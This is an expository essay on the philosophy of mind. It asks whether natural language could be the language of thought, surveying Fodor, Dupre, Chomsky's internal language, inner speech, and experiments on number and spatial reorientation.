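# Whether natural language could be the language of thought

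## What a language of thought is, and what "natural language" can mean

Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about whether people think in a natural language, which is a language such as English or Quechua that communities speak and children acquire. Some hold that people think in a separate inner medium and use natural language only to tell others the result. The modern debate dates from 1975, when the American philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that the mind works with inner sentences that belong to no language anyone speaks. Philosophers call this supposed inner language Mentalese.

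Whether an English speaker thinks in English depends on what "think" and "English" mean. Most people have noticed a silent voice in their heads that uses the words of their own language, and would probably say that they think in that language. "Think" can cover everything a mind does, including seeing and finding the way home, or only believing and reasoning. "English" can mean a language shared by hundreds of millions of people, or a mechanism in one person's head. In *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, the philosopher Gabe Dupre (2020) argues that the standard case against thinking in natural language treats English as the shared language, and loses most of its force once "English" refers to the mechanism.

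### The language of thought hypothesis

A language of thought is a system of mental representations with parts and a grammar, over which thinking operates. Dupre breaks the hypothesis that people have such a system into four claims:

1. Thinking consists in working on representations, which are items in the mind that stand for things.
2. The representations have constituent structure: they consist of smaller meaningful parts in a definite arrangement.
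3. Mental processes respond to that structure.
4. The representations do not, in general, work the way pictures and maps do.

The claim about representations comes with an account of belief. According to Rescorla (2023) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a person believes that p exactly when they stand in a certain relation to a mental representation that means that p. Hoping and fearing are other relations to the same sort of representation. Someone who hopes for rain and someone who fears it have inner sentences with the same meaning, but those sentences have different effects, for example on what each person infers or does.

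People don't store a sentence for every belief. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but had no inner sentence with that meaning until someone raised the matter. Fodor therefore applied the account only to beliefs that play a causal role in a train of thought. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed the difficulty using the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program had remarked that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, yet nothing in the program represented that idea. The usual reply, which Rescorla takes from Fodor, distinguishes the representations a system works on from the rules by which it works on them. The program represents positions on the board, and its habit of bringing the queen out early can be a by-product of how it handles those representations. The language of thought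 hypothesis doesn't require an inner sentence for such a habit.

Not every part of a sentence is a constituent. In "Anna sang and Peter danced", the words "Anna sang" form a constituent, whereas "sang and Peter" has no meaning of its own, although the three words stand next to each other. Pictures lack constituents of this kind. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compare the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of a red dog. Removing "red" from the phrase leaves "a dog", but the part of the picture that shows the redness also shows the dog. Maps have the further limitation that no map can be the negation of another or mean "either this or that", though a map of a park can leave out the rabbits. People do believe negative and conditional things, so theories that rely on maps and images alone have trouble explaining ordinary reasoning.

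Someone who believes that it is raining and the shops are shut can conclude that the shops are shut. On Fodor's version of the hypothesis, which models the mind on a computer, a mechanical operation draws this conclusion by detaching one half of an inner "and" sentence. The operation responds to the sentence's structure, so it works the same way whatever the two halves are about. That would explain why anyone who can draw this inference about rain and shops can also draw it about cats and dogs.

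Fodor adapted the two main arguments for the hypothesis from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had reasoned similarly about language. The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people have a finite stock of concepts but no obvious limit on the thoughts they can form with them. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory. People also have thoughts that nobody has had before, such as Porot and Mandelbaum's question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations in a year. A finite set of parts yields this ability if the rules for combining them can be applied again to their own results.

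According to the argument from systematicity, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but plenty of people could think that John loves Mary without being able to think anything about whales. We would expect this if the thought consists of parts that stand for John, loving and Mary, because the other thought needs only the same parts in a different arrangement. If thoughts had no parts, the ability to have one would give no reason to expect the other. Each part keeps its meaning when John and Mary swap the roles of lover and beloved. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, call this role-filler independence and count it among the marks of a language of thought.

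Neither argument is conclusive. Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so productivity is a claim about what people could do with unlimited time and memory. A sceptic can decline to explain an ability that no one displays. Systematicity doesn't involve infinity, but the evidence for it comes largely from the sentences people produce and understand, along with introspection. For animals and infants, Fodor and his co-author Zenon Pylyshyn had to appeal to learning instead. They argued that a creature that can learn that one thing stands in some relation to another can also learn the reverse.

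If the two arguments succeed, they show that thought has a medium with parts and a grammar. They don't help decide whether that medium is a natural language, because English is productive and systematic too. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", for example, are both English sentences made of the same words. Porot and Mandelbaum rule out natural languages by defining the language of thought as a formal language, comparable to the machine language of a computer, so it can't be Spanish or Haitian Creole. Dupre's broader usage suits the question better because it leaves open which language the language of thought is. Mentalese, a language of thought distinct from every natural language, is then one candidate.

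### Which thinking is in question

Fodor used the word "thought" very broadly. He wanted to show that psychologists who explain any mental capacity by appeal to representations need a structured medium for those representations, and he included vision among his cases. The visual system estimates the shapes, sizes and distances of things from patterns of light on the retina. Psychologists since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century have described this as a kind of unconscious inference. Navigation has also been explained by appeal to representations. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using an inner map of their surroundings, and after decades of resistance most researchers came to agree.

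We shouldn't expect any of this to take place in a natural language, since rats have none, and neither do the insects that some researchers credit with inner maps. Dupre calls it wildly implausible that natural language is the medium of perception or motor control, and remarks that "language of mentation" would have been a better name for Fodor's subject. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, suggest that different systems within one mind, and the minds of different species, use languages of thought with different vocabularies and rules. Human vision, for example, can represent a thing as red but perhaps not as democratic, and it may have no way of marking tense. If they are right, some languages of thought are certainly not natural languages, but a natural language could still be the medium in which a person believes that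 the government is democratic.

Dupre therefore confines the question to propositional thought. A propositional thought is a state of the whole person, has a complete content, and can combine with any other such thought in reasoning. For example, Maria's belief that the last bus leaves at ten is a state of Maria as a whole, whereas an estimate of the distance to the bus stop may belong only to her visual system. The belief's content is complete because it is true or false as it stands. She can also combine the belief with almost anything else she thinks, such as that the film is long, that taxis are expensive, or that her sister hates to be kept waiting. The philosopher Stephen Stich called states that combine this freely "inferentially promiscuous". It is disputed whether any animal or young infant has propositional thoughts, and Dupre leaves the question to experiment.

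### Public language and internal language

English, as most people understand the word, is a social object. Some people speak it better than others, and children learn it from the people around them. Conventions fix what its sentences mean. For example, if the members of a community take "The battle of Hastings was fought in 1066" to mean that the battle took place in that year, their language contains that pairing of sound and meaning. Chomsky calls a language in this sense an "E-language", though "public language" is a plainer term.

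Generative linguistics, the research programme that Chomsky founded, instead studies the system in a single speaker's mind that builds complex linguistic structures out of simpler ones. Chomsky calls this system an "I-language", and it may also be called the speaker's internal language. Two neighbours who both understand the sentence about Hastings share a public language, but each has a separate internal language. The two internal languages could in principle work quite differently, as long as they led the neighbours to pair the same sounds with the same meanings. People who don't share a public language could also have the same type of internal language. Generative linguists hold that internal languages are largely the same throughout the species, and on some recent proposals those of English and Japanese speakers are of exactly the same type.

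The audible difference between those two speakers comes from externalization, the set of processes that turn an internal linguistic structure into speech, sign or writing. Chomsky's example "Flying planes can be dangerous" may mean that it can be dangerous to fly planes, or that planes can be dangerous when they are in the air. In 1965 he explained the ambiguity by proposing that the speaker's grammar assigns the words two different underlying structures. In Dupre's terms, the internal language builds two unambiguous structures and externalization gives them the same sound. Many generative linguists now go further and treat even word order as a product of externalization. As they attribute more features of language to externalization, the internal language they describe looks less like anything a person could hear or read.

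These claims come from one school of linguistics, and Dupre himself describes them as tentative, but they give new content to the old idea that propositional thoughts are expressions of natural language. Dupre calls this idea the identification hypothesis. He means it as an empirical claim, like the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. If it is true, the ability to think and the ability to acquire and use a language depend centrally on the same system. The hypothesis could be true for one meaning of "language" and not the other, and Dupre defends it, with qualifications, only for internal language.

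So understood, the identification hypothesis is close to Fodor's position. On both views, the medium of thought can be private, largely innate and much the same in everyone, but they differ over the number of systems. For Fodor, a person first has a thought in Mentalese and then finds an English sentence to express it. If the identification hypothesis is true, the person already thinks with the linguistic structure and only has to pronounce it. The two views therefore explain having a word on the tip of one's tongue differently. Preston, in *Introduction: Thought as Language*, suggests that a believer in Mentalese could explain it as a finished thought that the thinker temporarily fails to translate. A defender of identification would have to say that the thinker has the linguistic structure but temporarily can't find its sound.

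The identification hypothesis also would not support someone who claims to think in English because they hear an English voice in their head. That voice has an English accent and English word order, but an internal language, as many generative linguists describe it, has neither.

### Four theses about thinking in language

People who say that we think in language have meant at least four different things:

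- All propositional thought takes place in a public language, so that an English speaker's beliefs are sentences of English.
- All propositional thought takes place in the thinker's internal language.
- Some thinking takes place in words, for instance in inner speech, the silent talking to oneself in a natural language.
- Language shapes thought, or is necessary for it, without being its medium.

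The idea that thought is a kind of talk goes back at least to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, and an opinion as a statement the soul makes to itself in silence. This is closest to the thesis about public language, since it models thought on ordinary conversation. But Plato does not say which language the soul uses, and *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* criticises scholars who find a universal language of thought in the passage. Among modern philosophers, Hauser defends the public-language thesis outright in *Natural language and thought: Doing without mentalese*.

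Augustine (354–430) took the opposite side in *De Trinitate*. He wrote that the word a person speaks in the heart is "neither Greek nor Latin, nor of any other tongue", and that the speaker adopts a sound or a nod as a sign for it only when someone else needs to know. Rescorla lists Augustine among the thinkers from whom the language of thought hypothesis gradually emerged. That ancestry is debatable, because Cary, in *Inner Word*, reads Augustine's inner word as having nothing to do with language of any kind. William of Ockham is a clearer forerunner. His *Summa Logicae* (c. 1323) contains the first systematic account of a mental language, including an analysis of how its expressions get their meaning from their structure. The idea faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and played little part in theories of the mind until Fodor revived it.

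Fodor rejected the theses about both public and internal language. In his view, someone who learns English learns which of its sentences correspond to which thoughts, and must already have the thoughts. He supported this with a list of properties that natural languages appear to have and thoughts appear to lack, such as ambiguity.

Gilbert Harman, another early advocate of a language of thought, reached a different conclusion. In *Language, thought, and communication* (1975), he contrasted a "decoding" view, on which hearers translate English into some other inner medium, with an "incorporation" view, on which English becomes part of the system they think with. He favoured incorporation. But in *Is There Mental Representation?* (1978) he claimed only that some mental representation is in language and allowed that most of it may not be, so he belongs with those who say that some thinking takes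 place in words. He was less sure that mental representations exist, but thought that if they do, some are almost certainly linguistic. Carruthers (1996), in *Language, Thought and Consciousness*, makes a similarly limited claim about conscious thinking. In *Conscious thinking* he grants that a person can also think by manipulating mental images, as when working out how to pack awkward objects.

Chomsky has wavered on this question, as Dupre documents. In 2007 he wrote that the arguments for a language of thought separate from natural language "do not seem to be compelling". In 2015 he called language an instrument of thought but declined to identify the two, then later in the same book wrote of a language of thought that the internal language provides. On the whole he has moved towards the thesis about internal language. He does not base this view on inner speech. In remarks that the website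 Cognition and Culture reproduces, he says that people who attend closely to their inner talk find only "odd little fragments", and that the language of thought lies deeper, out of reach of introspection, and is probably universal. The linguist and philosopher Wolfram Hinzen has developed the most detailed version of this position. He argues that the limits on what people can think often coincide with the limits of what grammar allows them to say.

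The last thesis on the list covers a wide range of opinion. Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett argued, on different grounds, that thought requires language. Asoulin (2016), in *Language as an instrument of thought*, finds that far too strong, given how well birds and insects compute times, distances and directions. He holds that the mechanisms underlying language structure some human thoughts and so give humans perspectives on the world that other animals lack. He means internal language, whereas the better-known hypothesis of Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf is that particular languages, such as English or Hopi, influence how their speakers think. Asoulin denies that a speaker of one language can think anything that a speaker of another cannot.

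Evidence for one of these theses often doesn't support the others. Inner speech supports, at most, the claim that some thinking takes place in words, which a believer in Mentalese could accept. If people with severe language loss can still reason, that counts against the claim that all propositional thought is in English. It counts against the claim that thought is in an internal language only if these people have lost that language itself, and not just the means of externalizing its products. Language could also shape thought even if there were no inner sentences.

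### Theories without inner symbols

Many cognitive scientists reject inner sentences. They disagree with those who accept them about symbols, which are discrete representations that can recur unchanged in different thoughts. An inner word for John, for example, would recur in the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. On symbolic theories, thinking is the manipulation of symbols. On subsymbolic theories, often called connectionism, mental processes are patterns of activation in networks, and no part of these patterns has to recur across thoughts as a word does. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that such theories leave systematicity unexplained. An engineer can build a network that represents both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, but can just as well build one that represents only the first, so the theory doesn't explain why every human mind can represent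 both. Some connectionists answer that human thought is less systematic than Fodor supposed. Others have designed networks in which the parts of a complex representation can be recovered by computation, although they are not literally present as pieces. Philosophers still disagree about whether such networks do without symbols or contain them in another form.

The identification hypothesis presupposes an answer to this dispute, because it equates natural language with the language of thought. Someone who thinks there is no language of thought has nothing to equate natural language with. Dupre therefore assumes the language of thought hypothesis without defending it, and notes that some connectionists cannot even state the identification. They can still give language a large part in human thinking, provided that its sentences contribute from outside the mind, as speech or writing.

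## Reasons to believe that some thinking is done in words

A person could do some thinking in words even if most of their beliefs were not sentences of any natural language. Philosophers who defend this modest claim have to show that the words are part of the thinking, since someone who thought in Mentalese could also silently put the results into words. They usually ask whether words are ever the vehicle of a thought, meaning what the thought consists of, as a written sentence consists of ink. Words might instead only aid thought, as a shopping list helps its owner remember what to buy. Much of the evidence for thinking in words is compatible with either role.

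### Inner speech

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tried to measure how much people talk to themselves. His participants wore headphones that bleeped at irregular intervals through the day, and at each bleep they noted what was passing through their minds. Everyone except the participants with schizophrenia reported inner speech, at anywhere from 7 to 80 per cent of the bleeps, and most reported it at more than half. The samples were small, and some participants may have described their thoughts as words only because they assumed that thoughts come in words.

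In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, Carruthers bases an argument on experiences of this kind:

1. Much conscious thinking seems, to the person doing it, to take place in sentences of a natural language.
2. The best explanation is that this thinking consists of imagining such sentences.
3. Therefore, much conscious thinking takes place in natural language.

The second premise relies on a theory of imagination. People who count the right-hand corners of an imagined letter F have trouble pointing to the answer, but not saying it aloud. When they count the nouns in a sentence they have just heard, saying the answer is harder than pointing to it. Carruthers infers that imagining a sight uses some of the machinery of seeing, and imagining a sound some of the machinery of hearing. Someone who imagines the sentence "The world is getting warmer" therefore uses their knowledge of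 English, and the sentence comes to mind with its grammar and meaning. It stays briefly in short-term memory, so the thinker can then wonder whether that thought was too hasty. Carruthers holds that a thought is conscious only if the thinker can think about it in this way, without interpreting their own behaviour.

People can imagine a sentence without thinking what it means, as when they run through a French sentence they don't understand or imagine a squeaky voice saying that grass is purple. Carruthers attributes the difference between such sentences and judgements to their causes and effects. A judgement, for example, often answers a question and tends to leave a lasting memory. But he admits that he doesn't know what gives an imagined sentence the role of a judgement, and he doubts that people can always tell the two apart by introspection. If they can't, their impression of thinking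 in sentences is weak evidence that those sentences are judgements.

The main alternative is that inner speech expresses thoughts that have already occurred in another medium. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds that thoughts themselves are never conscious, and that people are aware only of the sounds that accompany them. In the psychologist Willem Levelt's influential model of speaking, the speaker starts with a wordless message and then finds words for it. If people produce silent speech in the same way, they finish thinking before the words occur to them. Someone who thought in Mentalese and at once heard each thought in English would have the same experience as someone who thought in English, so the first premise doesn't support one theory over the other. Hurlburt's participants also sometimes reported a definite thought without any words or images.

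Carruthers later changed his mind and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), came to hold that an inner sentence expresses a belief or judgement but is not itself one.

The philosopher Keith Frankish argues that inner speech can be part of thinking, because it breaks a large problem into smaller ones that automatic processes can handle. In his example, a man wonders whether to go to a party and silently asks himself what it will be like. The question sets off automatic processes, which lead him to expect that an annoying colleague called Henry will be there. He says this to himself, considers an evening of Henry's company, and decides to stay at home. But a friend could have prompted the same expectation by asking the same question, and few people would call the friend's voice part of the man's thinking.

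Kompa (2023), in *Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought*, defines inner speech by its mechanism instead of by how it feels. In Levelt's model, a speaker first selects a concept that a word can express. The speaker then retrieves the word's grammatical properties, such as whether it is a noun and what gender it has, and only afterwards its sound and pronunciation. Kompa counts any mental episode that gets through the first two stages as inner speech, and argues as follows:

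1. Having a thought either engages those two stages or it doesn't.
2. If it does, it is inner speech by definition.
3. If it doesn't, the thought has no grammatical structure and no word meanings, because the speech system is where the mind processes these.
4. Therefore, any thought that has grammatical structure or word meanings is inner speech.

A believer in Mentalese will reject the third premise, since Mentalese is supposed to have its own grammar and meanings outside the speech system. Kompa anticipates this and replies that the mind would be more economical without Mentalese. Another problem is that the definition of inner speech covers episodes that are silent in every sense and even unconscious, so the conclusion is no longer about the voice that Hurlburt's participants noticed. Defining inner speech as the conscious experience wouldn't help either, because *Inner Speech and the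 Language of Thought* (2026) points out that any underlying mechanism is compatible with that experience.

Kompa also grants that nobody has explained how inner speech gets started if there is no earlier thought for it to express. Possible triggers include images, feelings and the habit of responding to things in words. Believers in Mentalese would similarly need to explain how inner sentences of Mentalese get started.

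### Whether inner speech contains words

These arguments assume that inner speech consists of words. Langland-Hassan questions this in *Are there Words in My Head?* (2026). Someone who imagines a car horn represents its sound, but there is no horn or noise in their head. Similarly, someone who imagines the sound of "It's hot" may represent those words without producing them. People do seem to be aware of how their inner speech sounds, since they can silently work out that "floor" and "oar" rhyme even though the endings are spelled differently.

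Daniel Gregory and Daniel Stoljar have suggested that something can represent a word and also be an instance of it. A photograph of the Hollywood sign represents the word "Hollywood", and anyone can read the word in the photograph. Langland-Hassan replies that this works only because the photograph reproduces the shapes of the letters. A photograph taken from directly above would still represent the sign, but it would show nine bars instead of the word. By analogy, inner speech would have to reproduce the sounds of words, and it is silent. It might have a structure that corresponds to those sounds, but that would not be enough, because the groove of a vinyl record has such a structure without being a sound.

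The disagreement over whether inner speech contains words depends partly on what a word is. The philosopher Wade Munroe proposes that something is an instance of a word if the speaker's knowledge of that word guided its production. By that standard, inner speech can contain words even though it is silent. Another argument is that inner speech contains words because people use it just as they use words. Langland-Hassan cautions that imagining a thing can serve the same purpose as using it without the thing being present, as when a person gets better at catching frisbees by imagining catching them.

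Langland-Hassan's earlier argument is a more serious problem for Carruthers. Only convention connects a word's sound with its meaning, so it is unclear how one mental state could represent both. What feels like a single inner sentence may be two states that occur together, one for the sound and one for the meaning. The thought would then more plausibly be the state that represents the meaning, and that state might be in Mentalese. Christopher Gauker avoids the problem by claiming that inner speech consists of soundless events in the brain, which are real words of a natural language. In his view, the imagined sounds only accompany these words and misrepresent them as audible. This would mean that we can literally think in words, but Gauker can no longer use the inner voice as direct evidence that we do.

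### Parsimony

Nobody doubts that people have public languages, whereas Mentalese is a theoretical posit. Hauser therefore appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that a theory should not assume more things than it needs. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. People certainly have public languages, in which they can express an unlimited range of contents.
2. We should not assume that they have a second language unless something requires it.
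3. Therefore, until something does, we should suppose that they think in the languages they speak.

Hauser adds what he calls the "streetlight principle", which is to look first where the light is best, other things being equal. Researchers can examine English directly, so it makes sense to find out how much of thought it can explain before they look for anything hidden. But this is advice about the order of research, and it would be good even if people thought in Mentalese.

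Occam's razor favours the simpler of two theories only if both explain the same facts. Fodor argued that infants and animals think without a natural language, and that children couldn't learn one unless they could already think. If he was right, children already have Mentalese when they start to speak, and the unnecessary assumption would be that they also come to think in words. Anyone who wants to use the razor against Mentalese must therefore explain thought without language in some other way. *Pinker on the thinker* tries to do this in response to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had cited people without any language who could repair broken locks. It argues that their skill may be evidence of visual imagery, but that spiders also build impressive things and nobody infers that they have an inner language. Kompa similarly suggests that simpler kinds of reasoning, such as association,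 could account for what animals and infants do. The dispute then depends on what those simpler processes can achieve, which parsimony can't settle.

Kompa's own version of the argument is about efficiency. Children learn to argue, ask questions and solve problems by talking with other people. When they later do the same things silently, switching to Mentalese and translating back and forth would be wasteful and might lose something. This is plausible but not decisive, because translation can be worth the effort. Computers, for example, routinely translate programs from the languages programmers use into code that the processor can run.

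Hauser also observes that the clearest cases of unlimited thinking occur in creatures that have languages with unlimited resources. We would expect this whether thought got its productivity from language or, as Fodor held, language got its productivity from thought. Even if a single system serves both, parsimony does not show that it is a public language, because Dupre's identification hypothesis, understood as a claim about internal language, also does without a separate Mentalese.

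### Exact number

A better argument would start from thoughts that people can't have without words, and exact numbers are the most promising example. Adults, infants and many animals can recognise sets of up to about three things exactly, and they can estimate the size of larger sets. It seems to take something more to know that a bowl contains exactly eight nuts and not nine. This suggests the following argument:

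1. People who have no number words can't think about exact numbers above about three.
2. People who have learned number words can.
3. The best explanation is that thoughts about exact numbers consist of number words.
4. Therefore, some thoughts consist of words.

The first premise rests mainly on research with the Pirahã, a group of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in Brazil. Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) reported that their language had words for roughly one, for two and for many. He tested six men and one woman, but most of his data came from four of the men. In the simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to make a matching row. In others, he arranged the objects differently, showed them for only a second, or put nuts into a can and took them out one at a time, asking after each whether any were left.

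The participants did well with two or three objects. With larger sets they were right about three-quarters of the time on the simplest task, but their accuracy fell to zero on several harder ones. Their average answer was still close to the correct number, so they weren't guessing at random. The standard deviation of their answers grew with the number of objects, staying at about 15 per cent of that number. American college students show about the same spread when they estimate quantities. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã were estimating, and that this was a rare case in which a language determines what its speakers can think.

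*Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for numbers above five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

*Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) describes new tests of the Pirahã's number words and their ability to match quantities. To test the words, the researchers showed people one spool of thread and added spools until there were ten, asking each time how many there were. With other participants, they started at ten and took spools away. When the number was rising, everyone used *hói*, which Gordon had translated as "one", for a single spool. When it was falling, some used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few" or "fewer", and Frank and colleagues concluded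 that Pirahã has no word for any exact number, even one.

In the matching tasks, which came before the test of words, 14 adults were asked to match sets of spools with rubber balloons. Nine of them also did the last task in the table.

| Task | What the participant had to match | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | An evenly spaced line of spools, in view | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven | A line of spools in irregular groups, in view | 50 of 56 |
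| Orthogonal | A line of spools pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | A line of spools that the experimenter then covered | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | Spools that the experimenter dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

Gordon's participants had made many errors on the one-to-one task, but Frank and colleagues' participants were almost perfect. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface, whereas their own spools stood on a flat table. Their participants had no word for "one", but evidently understood that one balloon too many or too few meant the quantities didn't match. The researchers infer that number words don't create the idea of exact quantity, but are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of a quantity when it is out of sight or arranged differently. According to the Cognition and Culture website, the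 neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene disbelieved the result and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment.

Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show that the Pirahã can think about the number eight. As Frank and colleagues point out, a participant can succeed on the one-to-one task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing how many there are. The tasks people failed required them to keep track of a quantity over time or across a change of layout. Every task that required a thought about exactly eight things also made one of these demands. The studies therefore don't show whether number words are the vehicle of these thoughts or a memory aid.

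In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) gave English speakers in Boston tasks similar to those given to the Pirahã. They prevented the participants from counting by having them repeat aloud a stream of speech as they heard it, a technique known as verbal shadowing. According to Love's *A Language Without Exact Numbers*, the participants could then only guess how many nuts were in the can, like the Pirahã. They had all learned to count as children, so the benefit of number words can't lie only in what they teach a child. Adults need the words while they are doing the task. But we would expect this whether the words are a vehicle of thought or an aid to memory.

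In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe defends the stronger interpretation. He argues that people can't think about exact numbers until they have learned a numeric code, a system of symbols with rules for forming an expression for each successive number. Their thoughts about numbers then consist of silently using the code. His case is strongest for large numbers, such as the prime number 523. Nobody can see or handle it, and it is hard to say what a thought about it would consist of other than such an expression. Munroe applies his claim only to certain abstract concepts, not to all thinking.

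Still, a numeric code need not be a natural language. Written numerals are also a numeric code, and people trained on an abacus can calculate by imagining its beads. So Munroe's argument would show that some thoughts consist of learned symbols, which are only sometimes words.

Munroe himself raises another difficulty for the view in *Semiotics in the head* (2023). People make slips in inner speech, as they do aloud. If someone means eight but silently says "seven", a believer in Mentalese can explain the slip as a mismatch between the thought and the word. But if the word is the thought, it is unclear what the word fails to match. Munroe accepts that there is good evidence for such slips, so he needs another account of what makes an inner word a mistake.

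### Combining information from separate mental systems

In 2002 Carruthers proposed a role for language that he considered more basic than its role in conscious thinking. He assumed that the mind contains specialised systems, each of which deals with one kind of subject matter, such as the shape of a space or the behaviour of other people. The language system has to receive information from all of them, because people can talk about all these things. It can also combine the information in one sentence. Carruthers's argument was roughly this:

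1. People have thoughts that combine information from different specialised systems.
2. In human beings, it is the language system that combines it.
3. Therefore, such thoughts are sentences of natural language.

Carruthers claimed only that humans happen to be built to need language for this purpose, not that every possible thinker would. He located the sentences at the level that Chomsky calls logical form, where a sentence has grammatical structure but no sound. A thought that exists only at this level is unconscious, but it usually becomes conscious if the thinker imagines how the sentence sounds. On this proposal, people therefore think in something closer to an internal language than to English as they hear it.

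The main evidence came from experiments on how people find their bearings after losing them. Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe trace this research to work by Ken Cheng in 1986. In a typical experiment, someone watches an object disappear into one corner of a rectangular room, then turns around with closed eyes until they no longer know which way they face. The room's shape narrows the object's location to two diagonally opposite corners, such as those with a long wall on the left. If one wall is a different colour, it shows which of the two is right. According to *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2005), adults use both the shape and the colour, but children under six don't.

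A thought like "left of the red wall" combines spatial information with colour. If that thought is a sentence, keeping the language system busy should prevent people from having it. In experiments published in 1999, adults who repeated speech as they heard it searched like young children and rats, which rely on the shape of the room. Adults who repeated a rhythm instead still used the colour, so the burden of a second task alone did not seem to be the cause.

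Later researchers had trouble repeating this. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (*Spatial reorientation*, 2007) and Ratliff and Newcombe (*Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, 2008) found that shadowing speech had weaker effects or no statistically significant effect. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, shadowing disrupted performance only when the instructions were unclear and irrelevant visual information made the task harder. People also performed about equally well whether they shadowed meaningful prose or nonsense syllables. Nonsense syllables have no sentence structure, so if grammar did the combining, prose should have disrupted performance more.

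Carruthers could reply that shadowing occupies the systems for hearing and pronouncing words but doesn't interfere with logical form. The later results would then not count against his proposal. But he could no longer cite the 1999 result as evidence, because it supports him only if shadowing interferes with the level of language at which the combining takes place.

### Thinking about one's own thoughts

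The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that words are tools with which people can examine their own thoughts. José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that nobody can consciously think about a thought without using words. He has in mind activities such as asking whether one belief supports another, or working out what someone else believes in order to predict what they will do. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out his argument in nine steps, which can be shortened to five:

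1. To think consciously about a thought, a person must represent it in a form that is itself available to consciousness.
2. That form must be either an image or a sentence.
3. It must also reveal how the thought is built out of its parts, which an image can't do.
4. A sentence of Mentalese would reveal this, but sentences of Mentalese are not available to consciousness.
5. Therefore, the person must represent the thought in a sentence of natural language.

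The sentence is usually in inner speech, though Bermúdez allows that people can also speak it aloud or write it down. His argument is compatible with Mentalese, because it concerns how people represent a thought when they examine it, and the thought itself could have occurred in another medium.

Bernués and Jorba object that people can do these things when they can't use inner speech. In a 1981 experiment, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a sequence of numbers aloud. They did no worse than other participants, and they answered faster. In another experiment, adults chose the most plausible ending for a silent cartoon, which sometimes meant working out what a character believed. Shadowing speech (repeating it aloud as they heard it) made them less accurate in general, but no more so when they had to work out beliefs. A third experiment, which used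 videos of actors dressed as animals, found that shadowing a rhythm was as disruptive as shadowing speech.

Some inner speech may survive a task like repeating numbers, which requires little grammar or vocabulary. Kompa, who accepts that inner speech can be unconscious, could appeal to this possibility. It is less useful to Bermúdez, because his argument requires the person to be conscious of the sentence.

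Bernués and Jorba also cite studies of young children, because they say inner speech develops at around six or seven. Children aged four to six learned to identify toys called "blickets" and said how sure they were of their choices. They became less sure when someone they took to be an expert disagreed. This suggests that they could assess their own beliefs, but Bernués and Jorba acknowledge that the children might have talked themselves through the task aloud. Some adults report that they have no inner voice. They do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but nobody has shown that they are unable to reflect on their beliefs, though research on them is recent and has not yet tested this directly.

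The criticism extends to the claim that words reveal the structure of a thought. Inner speech is often fragmentary, and someone may think just "supermarket!" when they realise that they need to get there before it closes. Bermúdez thinks such fragments are poorly suited to showing a thought's structure, and that fuller sentences are needed. When other philosophers objected that even full sentences are ambiguous, he replied that unconscious processes settle what an inner sentence means. Bernués and Jorba answer that those processes could settle the meaning of "supermarket!" just as well, in which case the extra words contribute nothing.

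If the additional words do matter, an ordinary sentence may not contain enough of them. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell argued that the grammar of everyday language can disguise the logical structure of what people say. To reveal that structure fully, a thinker might have to recite formulas that begin "for every x, if x is…", which few people other than logicians do. Bermúdez could answer that unconscious processes determine the meaning, while the words make the structure conscious. Bernués and Jorba don't find this distinction between meaning and structure in his reply to the objection about ambiguity, but nothing they say rules it out.

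In an example from Bernués and Jorba, someone sees from the street that the lights are on at home, although their partner should still be teaching. The person remembers a newspaper front page that mentioned a city holiday, and then that schools close early on such days. At the end they may say "Ah, she's home early" to themselves without having put any of the earlier steps into words. Bernués and Jorba still believe that inner speech is useful for reflection, because it directs attention to what a person is thinking.

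## Four objections and the answer from linguistics

Someone who accepts that people do some of their thinking in words can still reject the identification hypothesis, on which every propositional thought is an expression of natural language. Most philosophers have rejected it, because language seems to have properties that thought lacks. Dupre considers four objections of this kind, all of the same form:

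1. Natural language has a certain property.
2. The language of thought doesn't have that property.
3. Therefore, natural language isn't the language of thought.

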